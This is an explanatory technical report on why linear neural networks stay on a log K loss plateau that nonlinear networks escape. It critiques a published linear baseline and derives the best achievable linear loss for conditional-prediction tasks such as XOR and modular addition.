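# Why linear networks stay on a loss plateau that nonlinear networks escape

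## Plateaus, linear networks and conditional prediction

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. The loss often falls unevenly. It can stay almost level for thousands of steps, a stretch called a plateau, and then drop in a fraction of that time. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, describe this pattern in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The transformer often already has a partial solution during the plateau, and then its performance improves abruptly. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, trained several networks on a task in which one input changes the meaning of another. The nonlinear networks left the plateau, but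 a linear one did not.

### A name with four possible answers

Suppose a network receives a name and has to return a colour. Each name has four possible colours, and a second input, the selector z, determines which one is right. All sixteen combinations occur equally often.

| | z = 1 | z = 2 | z = 3 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | red | green | blue | yellow |
| Ben | green | blue | yellow | red |
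| Cleo | blue | yellow | red | green |
| Dan | yellow | red | green | blue |

The network gives each of the four colours a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so four equal logits give probabilities of 1/4 each. The loss is the cross-entropy, which for one example is −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the right colour. The loss on the whole task is the average over examples. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

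Take a network whose output for Ada does not depend on z. Each colour is right a quarter of the time, and the best such a network can do is to give each a probability of 1/4, at a loss of −log(1/4) = log 4 = 1.39 nats. Betting on a favourite makes things worse. With 0.7 on red and 0.1 on each of the others, the loss is 0.36 when red is right and 2.30 in the three other cases, which averages to 1.82. A network that does use the selector can put all its probability on the one right colour and pay −log 1 = 0. (Softmax never produces a probability of exactly 1, so strictly speaking zero is a limit. With the right logit ten points above the other three, the loss is already down to 0.00014.)

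The first answer is the marginal prediction, which ignores the selector and spreads probability over all candidates. The second is the conditional prediction, which uses the selector to pick the right candidate. For K equally likely candidates, the two losses are log K and 0, which are the two loss levels in Sahasrabudhe's task. Each name in that task has its own set of candidates, so a network must learn something about the names even to reach log K. In the colour table, a network that has learned nothing starts at log K.

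The table is difficult because neither input helps alone. Knowing that the name is Ada leaves four colours equally likely, and so does knowing that z is 1. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the part of a target that is not a sum of separate functions of each input. The product of two numbers has one, and so does XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. If a function is a sum f(name) + g(z), then for any two names and any two selector values, the diagonals of the resulting two-by-two square of values have equal sums. If we write 1 where the right colour is red and 0 elsewhere, Ada with z = 1 plus Ben with z = 2 gives 1 + 0, while Ada with z = 2 plus Ben with z = 1 gives 0 + 0, so no sum of separate functions can produce the red entries. Interactions vary in strength, and *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes a statistic, due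 to Friedman and Popescu, for the fraction of a model's variance that additive effects do not capture.

### How training moves and where it stalls

Training needs a rule for changing the weights, and the basic one is gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(w) collects the slopes of the loss L with respect to every weight, and each step moves the weights a little way against it:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t))

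Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. As η shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a smooth curve, called gradient flow, that obeys dw/dt = −∇L(w). Most of the theory concerns gradient flow because a differential equation is often easier to solve than a long sequence of steps.

Both procedures stop where the gradient is zero, which can be at a minimum or a saddle. At a local minimum, no nearby setting of the weights has a lower loss; at a global minimum, no setting anywhere does. At a saddle, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, helps distinguish these cases. Its eigenvalues measure how the loss curves along a set of perpendicular directions. If the smallest eigenvalue is negative, the loss falls in some direction; if all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum. *How to Escape Saddle Points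 Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) points out that when the smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero, the Hessian alone cannot determine what kind of point it is.

Gradient descent can take a long time to leave a saddle even when a way down exists. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) illustrate a saddle with the surface 5x² − y² in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. The surface's Hessian has eigenvalues 10 and −2 at the origin. With a learning rate of 0.01, every step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.02. If descent starts at x = 1 and y = 0.001, the loss drops from 5 to about 0.001 in the first 40 steps, as x nearly vanishes. It falls by only about 0.01 over the next 190 steps or so, because y grows by 2% a step but is still too small to affect the loss much. Another 116 steps bring y to 1, and the loss drops by a whole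 unit. With −0.01y² in place of −y², the downward slope is a hundred times shallower, and y needs about 34,500 steps to reach 1 instead of 349.

If y had started at exactly zero, it would never have moved, but such a start is very unlikely. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) proves that, for a smooth loss and small enough steps, the starting points from which gradient descent converges to a saddle with a negative eigenvalue have measure zero, so a random start has zero probability of being one of them. This result doesn't limit how long the escape takes. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) gives losses on which plain gradient descent, from a fairly natural random start, needs exponentially many steps to get past all the saddles. Adding small random perturbations reduces this to polynomially many.

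### Linear networks and two senses of "linear"

A linear network has no activation function, gate or attention. It only multiplies its input by matrices, so its logits are a linear function of the input. With two layers, the first matrix turns the input x into hidden values W₁x and the second turns those into the output:

W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x = Wx

Two linear layers collapse into one because the product of two matrices is itself a matrix. For example, let W₁ have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and let W₂ be the single row (3, −1). The input (1, 1) gives hidden values 3 and 1 and an output of 9 − 1 = 8. The product W₂W₁ is the row (3, 5), which gives 3 + 5 = 8 directly. Any number of matrices collapses in the same way, and constant offsets in each layer combine into one constant offset at the end. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, conclude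 that a linear network gains no expressive power from depth. A narrow hidden layer can even reduce expressive power by limiting the rank of the product. The collapse fails when something between the matrices depends on the input, such as a ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero.

A linear network's output is a linear function of its inputs, but depth changes how the output depends on the weights. A two-layer network with one weight per layer computes abx. If the correct output is x and the inputs have unit variance, the squared-error loss is ½(1 − ab)², and its slope with respect to a is −b(1 − ab). At a = b = 0.001, that slope is about −0.001. A single-layer model wx that starts from the same function, with w = 0.000001, has a slope of about −1. The two models can represent exactly the same functions, but each weight in the deeper model initially changes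 a thousand times more slowly. At a = b = 0, the deeper model's weights do not change at all, although its loss is far from the minimum.

These two properties are easy to confuse, partly because of the terminology. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) follows a common usage in which a "linear model" is linear in its weights but may contain any nonlinear function of the inputs. In that sense θx₁x₂, with one weight θ, is a linear model but not a linear network, and it can represent an interaction between x₁ and x₂.

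| Model | Linear in the inputs? | Linear in the weights? | Can it represent x₁x₂? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ | yes | yes | no |
| a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), a small deep linear network | yes | no | no |
| θx₁x₂ | no | yes | yes |
| two-layer ReLU network | no | no | approximately, with enough units |

A deep linear network, meaning one with two or more weight matrices, is linear in its inputs but not in its weights. Theorists study such networks because they can represent only linear maps, yet training them is a non-convex problem in which saddles are a possible obstacle. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) recommends them as a tractable way to isolate the effect of depth on learning. Saxe and colleagues found long plateaus and rapid drops in deep linear networks too, so a plateau alone doesn't show that a network is unable to reach a lower loss.

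### Conditional computation

Suppose a linear network receives the name and the selector z from the colour table side by side, each encoded as four digits with a one marking the value and zeros elsewhere. Setting z to 1 then adds the same four numbers to the four logits, whatever the name. But to match the table, z = 1 should favour red for Ada and green for Ben. This requires conditional computation, in which one input changes what the network does with another.

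The most direct way to make a prediction conditional on a selector z is to let the weights depend on z, so that the network computes W(z)x instead of Wx. *Neural Network Regularization via Robust Weight Factorization* (2014) describes gated models this way and calls z the "context" for x. In *Gated networks* (2015), Sigaud, Masson and colleagues define the whole family by one operation, multiplying the outputs of at least two neurons.

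Engineers often use "conditional computation" more narrowly. In *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015), the term means activating only some of a network's units, depending on the input. A 2024 survey by Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues, *Conditional computation in neural networks*, likewise covers networks that skip input tokens, whole layers or parts of layers. Saving computation is one of the main reasons for building them. This report uses the broader sense, in which a network that runs every unit on every example still performs conditional computation if z changes how it processes the name.

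Leaving the marginal prediction also differs from grokking, a form of sudden generalisation in which performance on unseen examples rises sharply long after the network has fitted its training examples. A network at 1.39 nats on the colour table has not fitted even its training examples. Sahasrabudhe therefore treats the move from marginal to conditional prediction as related to the move from memorisation to generalisation, but distinct from it.

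### Waiting at a saddle or out of room

Two networks can stall at 1.39 nats with identical loss curves even though only one of them can improve further. That network is near a saddle, where the loss decreases in some direction but the weights have barely begun to move along it, while the other has reached the lowest loss its architecture permits. Dauphin and colleagues warn that the plateaus around saddles give the illusion of a local minimum. Conversely, a network that cannot improve further can look like one that needs more training.

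One network can stop improving for good at a set of outputs where another only pauses. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) prove that the best solution of a narrow network remains a point of zero gradient in any wider network of the same architecture. Under mild conditions that point is a saddle in the wider network, which can keep reducing the loss from there. Their theorem covers adding units but not adding an activation function or a gate to a linear network. The possibility at issue here is that those changes also let a network improve where the original could not.

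A third possibility is a local minimum that is not global, meaning that better solutions exist elsewhere. Saxe and colleagues cite an earlier proof that deep linear networks with squared error have no such minima. That result does not automatically carry over to cross-entropy loss.

Training for longer can show that a plateau has a way down, but it cannot show that there is none, because the slope may be too shallow for the loss to drop during the run. A firmer test is to compute the best linear loss, which is the lowest loss any linear network can reach on the task. If a linear network's loss is above that level, the network may escape with more training or it may be stuck. If its loss equals the best linear loss, no choice of weights can lower it, so the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. The question for the linear network that stayed at log K is whether it was at a saddle it could still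 escape or had already reached the best linear loss.

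## The experiment: a linear network stays at log K, three nonlinear networks leave it

Sahasrabudhe's task replaces the names and colours with strings of letters and digits. A six-character string B replaces the name, a two-character selector z selects one of K candidates, and the correct answer is that candidate, a four-character string A. For instance, the string q7m2xa might have the candidates k3f9, k8qa, p2x7 and w05d, each with its own z. As with the colours, the marginal prediction then has a loss of log 4 nats, and the conditional prediction has a loss of zero.

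The task is based on an earlier benchmark. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) had transformers predict one of K random strings that shared a partner. There was no selector to indicate which string was correct, so the lowest possible loss was log K. With the selector z added, a network can get its loss below log K.

### The task and the z-shuffle gap

A dataset has n_b different strings B with K targets each, which makes D = n_b × K pairs. In the main series of runs, n_b was 1,000 and K took ten values from 3 to 36, so D ranged from 3,000 to 36,000. No two strings share a target, so A alone determines B.

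The main network is a transformer with four layers and a width of 128. Sahasrabudhe counts about 600,000 weights, but a standard transformer with these dimensions would have closer to 790,000, even without its embeddings. The network reads eleven tokens: a start marker, the six characters of B, a separator, the two characters of z and another separator. It then predicts A one character at a time, and each prediction can draw on the earlier characters of A. Sahasrabudhe trained it with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that scales each weight's step separately, using batches of 128 examples and a learning rate of 0.001.

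A loss near log K suggests that a network is ignoring z, and the z-shuffle gap provides a more direct test. At each check the network processes the same batch twice, once as it stands and once with the selectors randomly exchanged among the examples. The gap is the difference in average loss:

Δz = L(z shuffled) − L(z intact)

Shuffling keeps every selector in the batch but breaks the match between selectors and answers. If a network's output does not depend on z, shuffling does not change the loss, and the gap is zero. A network that relies on z does much worse after the shuffle. For example, suppose a network has learned the colour table and puts the logit of its chosen colour ten points above the others. With a random selector, it chooses the wrong colour three times out of four. Each wrong choice adds about 10 nats of loss, so the gap is about 7.5 nats. Sahasrabudhe considers a network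 to have started using z when the gap exceeds 0.1 nats at three checks in a row.

### Three architectures that leave log K

The transformer's loss fell to about log K within a few hundred steps, and the z-shuffle gap on this plateau was zero. For K from 3 to 36, the plateau was at 1.01 ± 0.02 times log K, rising from about 1.1 to about 3.6 nats. This match is the main evidence that the network was making the marginal prediction. The length of the selector made little difference. With K = 10 and selectors of one to four characters, the plateau was between 2.32 and 2.39 nats, compared with log 10 = 2.30. In every run of the main series, the loss later dropped sharply to near zero.

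Sahasrabudhe then tried two other nonlinear architectures, a gated MLP and a recurrent neural network (RNN). A gated MLP is a stack of fully connected layers in which some units multiply the outputs of others. An RNN reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a set of hidden values after each one. Both showed the same plateau at log K, followed by the same sharp drop.

The wait grew with the dataset at a different rate in each architecture. Sahasrabudhe measured the wait τ as the number of steps until the loss fell below half of log K, and fitted a power law in the dataset size D, τ ∝ D^δ. The exponent δ was 1.70 for transformers, 1.62 for gated MLPs and 1.47 for RNNs, so doubling the dataset would multiply the wait by about 3.2, 3.1 and 2.8 respectively. These figures are rough because K and D rose together in the runs used for the fits. The main series of transformer runs also had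 1,000 strings but gave an exponent of only 1.19, and Sahasrabudhe does not explain the difference.

Attention is probably not essential, since all three architectures escape and neither a standard gated MLP nor a standard RNN has any. It is harder to tell whether explicit multiplication is essential. Attention, gates and the most common modern RNNs all multiply quantities that depend on the input. A plain RNN's only nonlinearity is its activation function, but Sahasrabudhe does not specify which kind of RNN the comparison used.

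### The linear baseline

The evidence on linear networks comes from one paragraph in an appendix. Sahasrabudhe trained a two-layer linear network of width 128, with the same tokenizer and dataset, for up to 30,000 steps. Its loss stayed at log K and its z-shuffle gap at zero. Sahasrabudhe infers that the transition "requires nonlinear conditional computation". In this explanation, a linear model can represent the marginal prediction P(A | B), but the conditional prediction P(A | B, z) needs a nonlinear interaction between B and z. Sahasrabudhe therefore lists "Linear networks suffice" as falsified in a table of seven candidate explanations for the plateau.

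The conclusion fits the colour table, but the run supports it less strongly. The run can test conditional computation only if the linear network can reach log K and only the interaction between B and z keeps it from going lower. The published description doesn't establish either condition, and it omits the value of K and the learning rate. The result presumably rests on one random seed, Sahasrabudhe's stated default.

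Sahasrabudhe says the linear network stays on the plateau "permanently", based on 30,000 training steps. That is much longer than the 8,750 steps the slowest transformer in the main series spent on the plateau. But three transformer runs with K = 20 and a learning rate of 0.003 took 30,300 steps on average to halve their loss, so a cut-off at 30,000 would have ended at least one of them too early. In a two-level version of the task with 200,000 pairs, a transformer stayed at log 200 for 100,000 steps, which Sahasrabudhe suggests was probably because the dataset was so large. Comparing the linear network's final loss with the best loss a linear network can reach would be a firmer test, but Sahasrabudhe gives neither the exact final loss nor the best linear loss.

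The zero z-shuffle gap is weaker evidence than it seems that the linear network ignores z. The gap is a good test for a transformer, but a linear network on a balanced table has a gap of zero even when its output depends on z. Suppose a linear network for the colour table gives every colour a logit of 0, but adds 1 to red whenever z = 1. Its average loss is 1.41 nats, slightly worse than log 4. Each colour is the correct answer equally often at z = 1, and on average shuffling z does not change that, so the loss stays at 1.41 and the gap is zero. This follows from the definition of the gap, and Sahasrabudhe does not report it as a result. In the string task, chance imbalances could produce a small gap, but even if the gap were zero, we could not tell whether the linear network had ignored z or had used it without lowering the loss.

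### "In both directions"

In the main text, Sahasrabudhe writes that linear networks stay at log K "in both directions", meaning the task described so far, from B and z to A, and its reverse, from A to B. The claim is hard to understand for the reverse task, which has no ambiguity. Each A belongs to exactly one B, so there is no set of K candidates over which a network could spread its probability.

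A network that had learned only which 1,000 strings exist, and not which target goes with which input, would have a loss of log 1,000 = 6.91 nats on the reverse task. This loss does not depend on K and is well above log 36 = 3.58, the highest plateau in the main series. To stay at log K, a linear network would have to narrow the 1,000 strings down to about K and then stop, and there is no apparent reason in the task for it to do so. The appendix mentions only P(A | B) and P(A | B, z), both from the original direction. The phrase may be a mistake, or it may refer to a run the appendix does not describe.

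The transformer learned the reverse task, but slowly. With K = 5, the delay before it learned was 2,650 steps in the reverse direction and 600 in the original one, and with K = 36 it was 13,050 and 7,600. Sahasrabudhe explains that the original task has groups of targets that share a string, so one mechanism for using z can serve all of them, whereas the reverse task requires the network to memorise each pair separately. The comparison uses only one random seed, and the reverse task also has a longer answer, six characters instead of four. Still, a network can evidently take thousands of steps to learn a task in which no input changes the meaning of another. If a linear network did fail on the reverse task, its failure would therefore need an explanation other than the missing interaction between B and z.

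### Characters or whole strings

A more serious difficulty is how the linear network receives B. In the colour table, each name has its own digit, or indicator. Each indicator has its own column of weights, so a linear network can store a separate set of logits for each name. If each of the 1,000 strings had its own indicator, the network could store the marginal prediction as a lookup table with one entry per string.

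But Sahasrabudhe gave the linear network the same character-level tokenizer as the others. The transformer's input of eleven tokens only adds up if B takes six of them and z takes two. The natural way to feed six characters to a linear network is with 36 indicators per position, 216 in all. The logits are then a sum of six contributions, one per position, and the network has no entry for the string as a whole.

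This restricts even the marginal prediction. If four strings begin with ab, cd, ad and cb and agree in their last four characters, any given logit must have the same sum over the first two strings as over the other two, by the diagonal rule that the red entries of the colour table broke. Random strings seldom form such sets of four, but when K is large, counting the adjustable numbers also shows that the network is restricted. The 36 indicators for a position always add up to one, so only 6 × 35 + 1 = 211 of the numbers behind each logit are independent, including the constant offset. The first character of A has 36 logits, and adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the softmax output, which leaves 35 × 211 = 7,385 numbers to adjust. With K = 20, the targets of one string begin with 15.5 different characters on average, and the marginal prediction fixes the probability of each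 relative to the others. This gives 14.5 conditions per string, or about 14,500 for 1,000 strings, nearly twice as many as there are numbers to adjust. A linear network on character indicators therefore cannot, in general, hold the marginal prediction for all 1,000 strings, although it usually could for 200. With K = 3 there are only about 1,900 conditions, so the count doesn't show whether the network can hold it.

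This deduction from the published set-up is not Sahasrabudhe's own finding. It assumes that the strings are random, as they were in the 2025 benchmark. For large K, it contradicts the statement that a linear model can represent P(A | B), unless the linear network received B in another form.

Predicting A one character at a time, as the transformer does, would cause a similar problem for a linear network. Take q7m2xa, whose candidates are k3f9, k8qa, p2x7 and w05d. Without z, the first character is k half the time and p or w a quarter of the time each, so the average loss on it is 1.04 nats. After a k, two candidates remain, which adds log 2 half the time, or 0.35 nats on average. The remaining characters are certain, so the total is 1.39 nats, or log 4. To reach this total, the network has to predict 2 after p for q7m2xa, but for another string p may be followed by a different character.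 The network must therefore use B and the first character of A together, which is an interaction. So even without z, reaching a total loss of log K on this task requires some conditional computation.

Perhaps the linear network predicted all four characters at once. The MLP baseline in Sahasrabudhe's 2025 benchmark did this by joining the embeddings of all the input characters into one long vector and computing the logits for every output position together. Such a network cannot take the first character of A into account when it predicts the second. For q7m2xa, its loss would be 1.04 nats on the first character and 1.39 on each of the other three, or 5.20 in total. The average per character is 1.30, just below log 4. With K = 20 and random targets, the expected loss is about 10.7 nats in total and 2.7 per character, compared with log 20 = 3.00.

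| How the network reads B and predicts A | Lowest loss without z at K = 20, in nats | Can a linear network reach it with 1,000 random strings? |
|---|---|---|
| each B and each A as one symbol | 3.00 | yes, in the limit |
| B as characters, A one character at a time | 3.00 in total | generally not |
| B as characters, all of A at once | about 10.7 in total, 2.7 per character | generally not |

Only the set-up in the first row gives the reported result without difficulty, and it does not match "same tokenizer". A network that has learned nothing and gives all 36 characters equal probability has a loss of log 36 nats per character, which equals log K when K = 36. If the linear run used K = 36 and the reported loss was an average over characters, such a network would therefore appear to have reached the marginal prediction. Nothing in the appendix indicates that this happened or rules it out.

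It would also help to know exactly what the loss measures in the transformer runs. At K = 36 the dataset has 36,000 pairs, so one pass in batches of 128 takes 281 steps. If the loss is a total over the four characters, it starts near 4 log 36 = 14.3 nats and has to fall to 3.6 "within a few hundred steps", after perhaps one to three passes. That is very fast for storing 36,000 arbitrary strings. The speed might come from some regularity in how Sahasrabudhe generated the targets, or from a loss that weights the four characters unequally. Either would change what a network must learn to reach log K.

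### Separating the possible causes

If the linear network did read characters, it could neither combine B with z nor treat the six characters of B as one string. Leaving out the selector z, as in the 2025 benchmark, would separate these two obstacles, because the task would then involve no interaction between B and z. No network can do better than the marginal prediction on that task. With 1,000 random strings and K = 20, a linear network on character indicators should still end with a higher loss than that prediction, for the reason given above. If it did, its failure on the full task would no longer be good evidence about the interaction between B and z in particular. Sahasrabudhe reports no such run for the linear network.

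The comparison between architectures also changes several things at once. The transformer has four layers, attention and activation functions, while the linear network has two layers and no attention or activation functions. A cleaner experiment would remove the gates and activation functions from the gated MLP and keep the same depth, width, input format and training settings. If only the original escaped the plateau, the missing nonlinearity would be the only difference left to explain it. Restoring the gates without the activation functions could then show whether multiplication is enough to escape.

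Sahasrabudhe says the code, data-generation scripts and trained checkpoints are in a public repository, synass-lens. If the repository includes the script for the linear run, that script would show how the network took B as input, how it predicted A and what value of K was used. No independent replication of the linear result appears to have been published as of October 2026. The nearest related work is Álvarez Lucendo's master's thesis from Delft, *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, which argues that how fast a language model memorises a sequence depends on how hard the sequence is to identify from its context, not on how much information it contains. That gives some independent support to the idea that the conditional part of a task is what makes it slow to learn, but the thesis doesn't address the limits of linear networks.

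Giving each string its own indicator removes most of these complications. A linear network can then represent the marginal prediction, log K has one clear meaning, and a reader can calculate the best linear loss by hand.

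## Why a linear network cannot do better

A linear network that receives a name B and a selector z side by side has separate weights for each. The logit of any answer c is therefore a sum of two terms:

ℓ_c(B, z) = f_c(B) + g_c(z)

Here f_c(B) is what the name adds to the score of c, and g_c(z) is what the selector adds. Extra layers collapse into one matrix, so they don't change this form. A constant offset doesn't change it either, because it can go into either term. The form also holds for any encoding that keeps the name and the selector in separate entries of the input.

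The red entries of the colour table are not a sum of a function of the name and a function of the selector. A network with additive logits can still sometimes pick the right colour, because it only has to give that colour a higher logit than the others, not reproduce the table's ones and zeros. Sahasrabudhe does not calculate how low the loss of a linear network can go, but a few lines of algebra are enough to find out.

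### XOR

XOR is the smallest case, with two names and two selectors, each labeled 0 and 1. The answer is "yes" if the name and selector differ and "no" if they match. With two answers, the loss depends only on d, the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is d if the right answer is "yes" and −d if it is "no".

Because the logits are additive, the four differences obey the diagonal rule:

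d₀₀ + d₁₁ = d₀₁ + d₁₀

The four margins are −d₀₀, d₀₁, d₁₀ and −d₁₁, so they add up to zero. The curve log(1 + e^(−m)) is convex (it bends upwards everywhere), and the average of a convex function's values is never below its value at the average input. The average loss is therefore at least log(1 + e⁰) = log 2 = 0.69 nats. It equals log 2 only if all four margins are equal, and therefore zero. A linear network thus reaches its lowest loss only with the marginal prediction.

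Suppose a linear network has d₀₀ = −3 and d₀₁ = d₁₀ = 3. It gets these three cases right, with a loss of 0.05 nats each. But the diagonal rule forces d₁₁ to be 9 when it should be negative, which gives a loss of 9.00 nats in that case and an average of 2.29. This network is 75% accurate, while the marginal prediction is no better than random guessing, because the bound of log 2 limits the loss that training lowers and not the accuracy.

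### Modular addition and the colour table

The colour table is equivalent to addition modulo 4. If we number the names 0 to 3 from Ada to Dan, the selectors 0 to 3, and the colours 0 to 3 in the order red, green, blue, yellow, then the correct colour's number is the remainder when name + selector is divided by 4. Researchers who study grokking often use the same kind of task with a larger modulus p.

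For any p, the loss on one example is log Σ_c e^(ℓ_c) minus the logit of the right answer. If we fix a name and let the selector run through its p values, every answer is right exactly once, so the average of f over the right answers equals its average over all answers. The same is true of g if we fix the selector and vary the name. Over the whole table, the mean logit of the right answer therefore equals the mean of all the logits. A linear network cannot raise the logits of the right answers above the rest on average, whatever its weights.

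The exponential function is convex too, so for any p numbers

log Σ_c e^(ℓ_c) ≥ log p + (mean of the ℓ_c)

Averaging over the table and subtracting the mean right logit cancels the two means, so the loss is at least log p. It equals log p only if all p logits are the same on every example. For the colour table, the lowest loss a linear network can reach is therefore exactly log 4, or 1.39 nats.

The proof relies on each answer in the table being equally common and on neither input alone giving any information about the answer. Leaving out even one cell breaks the second condition. If the training set lacks Ada with z = 1, where the answer is red, then Ada's remaining colours are green, blue and yellow. A linear network can lower the red logit for Ada and reduce its loss on those three examples to log 3, which brings the average over the 15 training examples down to 1.33 or less. It then gives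 almost no probability to red on the missing cell, where red is the right answer. A linear network can get its training loss below log p on an incomplete table by learning something that makes its predictions on the unseen cells worse.

### When each name has its own candidates

The bound also holds when each name has its own K candidates, as the strings in Sahasrabudhe's task do, provided that each answer is right for the same number of names at every value of the selector z. If K = 4 and red is a candidate for eight names, for example, red must be right for two of them at each value of z. The proof is the same, except that the average runs over each name's K candidates, and any probability on other answers only adds to the loss. If the condition fails, the selector alone makes some answers more likely, and the best linear loss is below log K.

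The loss can fall a little below log K even though the network still gets many examples wrong. To find out whether a linear network can get every example right, take one name B, and let σ(z) be the right answer for each selector z. Let π be any other way of pairing the same K candidates with the K selectors. If the network is right for every z, then

f_σ(z)(B) + g_σ(z)(z) ≥ f_π(z)(B) + g_π(z)(z)

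and the inequality is strict wherever the two pairings differ. Now add up the inequalities for all K selectors. Each candidate appears once on each side, so the f terms cancel, and what remains is

Σ_z g_σ(z)(z) > Σ_z g_π(z)(z)

The correct pairing must therefore have a higher total of g terms than any other pairing of the same candidates, which makes it the maximum-weight matching for the weights g. This inequality doesn't depend on the name, and two different pairings can't both have the highest total. So once g is fixed, a set of K candidates can match the selectors in only one way. Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan have the same four colours in four different pairings, so a linear network can get all four selectors right for at most one of the four names.

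Two names can conflict even if they share only some of their candidates. Suppose one name has red at z = 1 and green at z = 2, and another has them reversed. Whatever their other candidates are, swapping red and green shows that the network can get the first name right only if g_red(1) + g_green(2) is larger than g_green(1) + g_red(2), and the second only if it is smaller, so no g works for both. Conversely, if a single g makes every name's pairing its unique maximum-weight matching, then by the duality theory of matching problems each name has f terms that make all its answers right. A linear network can therefore solve the task exactly when such a g exists.

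For the string task, the result depends on what counts as an answer. If the network predicts characters, the strings share 36 possible answers at each position. In a dataset of 1,000 random strings with K = 20 and the same 20 selectors for every string, about 71,000 combinations of two strings and two selectors should contain a swap like the one with red and green, counting only the first character of the target. If each string has its own indicator, the best loss without z is 2.67 nats on average. Using z can lower this only slightly, by fitting chance imbalances in the dataset. It adds 19 × 35 = 665 adjustable numbers, and a standard statistical estimate of what they gain by fitting noise in 20,000 examples is 665/40,000, or about 0.02 nats.

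### When each target is its own class

No two strings in Sahasrabudhe's task share a target. If the network treats each of the 20,000 targets as a separate class, no two strings can conflict, and a linear network can solve the task. It can use the logits

ℓ_A(B, z) = α[A belongs to B] + β[A has selector z]

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The string contributes one term and the selector the other, so the logits contain no product of the two. The right target scores α + β. The 19 other targets of the same string score α, the 999 other targets with the same selector score β, and the remaining 18,981 score 0. With α = β = 15, the loss is

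log(1 + 1,018e⁻¹⁵ + 18,981e⁻³⁰) ≈ 0.0003

compared with log 20 = 3.0 for the marginal prediction.

This works because a target is now only a label for a pair of inputs, and the network can copy each half of the pair separately. The loss even splits into two parts:

log(1 + 999e^(−α)) + log(1 + 19e^(−β))

The part with α measures how uncertain the network is about the string, and the part with β measures how uncertain it is about the selector. The only multiplication is in the softmax, which turns the sum α + β into the product e^α·e^β. This product is enough to pick out the one target that fits both inputs.

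Such a network also would not need to pause at log K. If gradient descent trains a single weight matrix from zero, α and β start to grow at the same rate. β needs to reach only about 3 to offset the 19 wrong selectors, while α needs to reach about 7 to offset the 999 wrong strings. The network therefore rules out the wrong selectors before the wrong strings, and its loss passes log 20 on the way down. Sahasrabudhe found the opposite order in transformers, which first narrow the output to the string's candidates. A network with two matrices and small initial weights can learn more slowly, but it can represent the same solution.

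This solution still exists when the input is split into characters, because the network can replace the α term with α times the number of positions at which B matches the string that A belongs to. Only the right string matches at all six positions. A hidden width of 128 is also enough. If each string has its own indicator, the network can map each indicator to a random direction in 108 of the hidden units and give each of the 20 selectors one of the remaining units. With the same scores of 15 for a perfect match, the average loss is about 0.001.

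The input encoding can also make a task easy. If the input has one indicator for every combination of name and selector, a linear network's weights become a lookup table that can store any answers.

| Inputs | Answers | Best linear loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| name and z separately | four shared colours | 1.39, the same as without z |
| one indicator per name–z pair | four shared colours | 0, in the limit |
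| string and z separately, K = 20 | 20,000 targets, each its own class | 0, in the limit |
| string and z separately, K = 20 | first character of the target | about 2.65, against 2.67 without z |

These results make the reported linear baseline harder to interpret. If Sahasrabudhe's linear network treated each string and each target as one symbol, it could have reached a loss below log K, so a missing interaction between B and z cannot explain why it stayed at log K. The network more likely predicted characters, as in Sahasrabudhe's 2025 benchmark. In that case the strings do conflict, but the best linear loss is still not log K. The claim that a linear network can make the marginal prediction but not the conditional one holds for tasks like the colour table, where the names share their answers and each name has its own indicator.

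### Why depth adds no bad local minima

A bound limits how low the loss can go, but training might still end higher, at a non-global local minimum. This cannot happen with a single weight matrix. The cross-entropy is convex in the logits and the logits are linear in the weights, so the loss is convex in the weights and every local minimum is global. The loss of a deep linear network is not convex in the weights. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes the results on such networks as early, though not strong, evidence that practical networks have no bad local minima.

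Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, analyzed linear networks with one hidden layer and squared error. Without a narrow hidden layer, the best linear map is ordinary least-squares regression. With only p hidden units, the network can pass on at most p independent directions, so the best it can do is keep the p directions that account for the most variation in the regression's predictions. Baldi and Hornik proved that, under mild conditions on the data, every other point of zero gradient is a saddle, including those where the network keeps the wrong p directions. They noted that gradient descent could in theory get stuck at a saddle, but simulations suggested this was unlikely.

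They also conjectured that deeper linear networks have no bad local minima. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved this for squared error, though not for cross-entropy, with any number of layers and any widths. His proof assumes that XYᵀ, the matrix that records how the inputs vary together with the outputs, has full rank. A pure interaction violates this assumption. In XOR, for example, if we code the inputs and outputs as +1 and −1, each input is uncorrelated with the output, so XYᵀ is zero. The theorem therefore does not cover the kind of task on which the linear network stalls.

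*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) closes both gaps. It proves that every local minimum is global for any convex, differentiable loss, including cross-entropy, and makes no assumption about the data. The theorem does require every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers.

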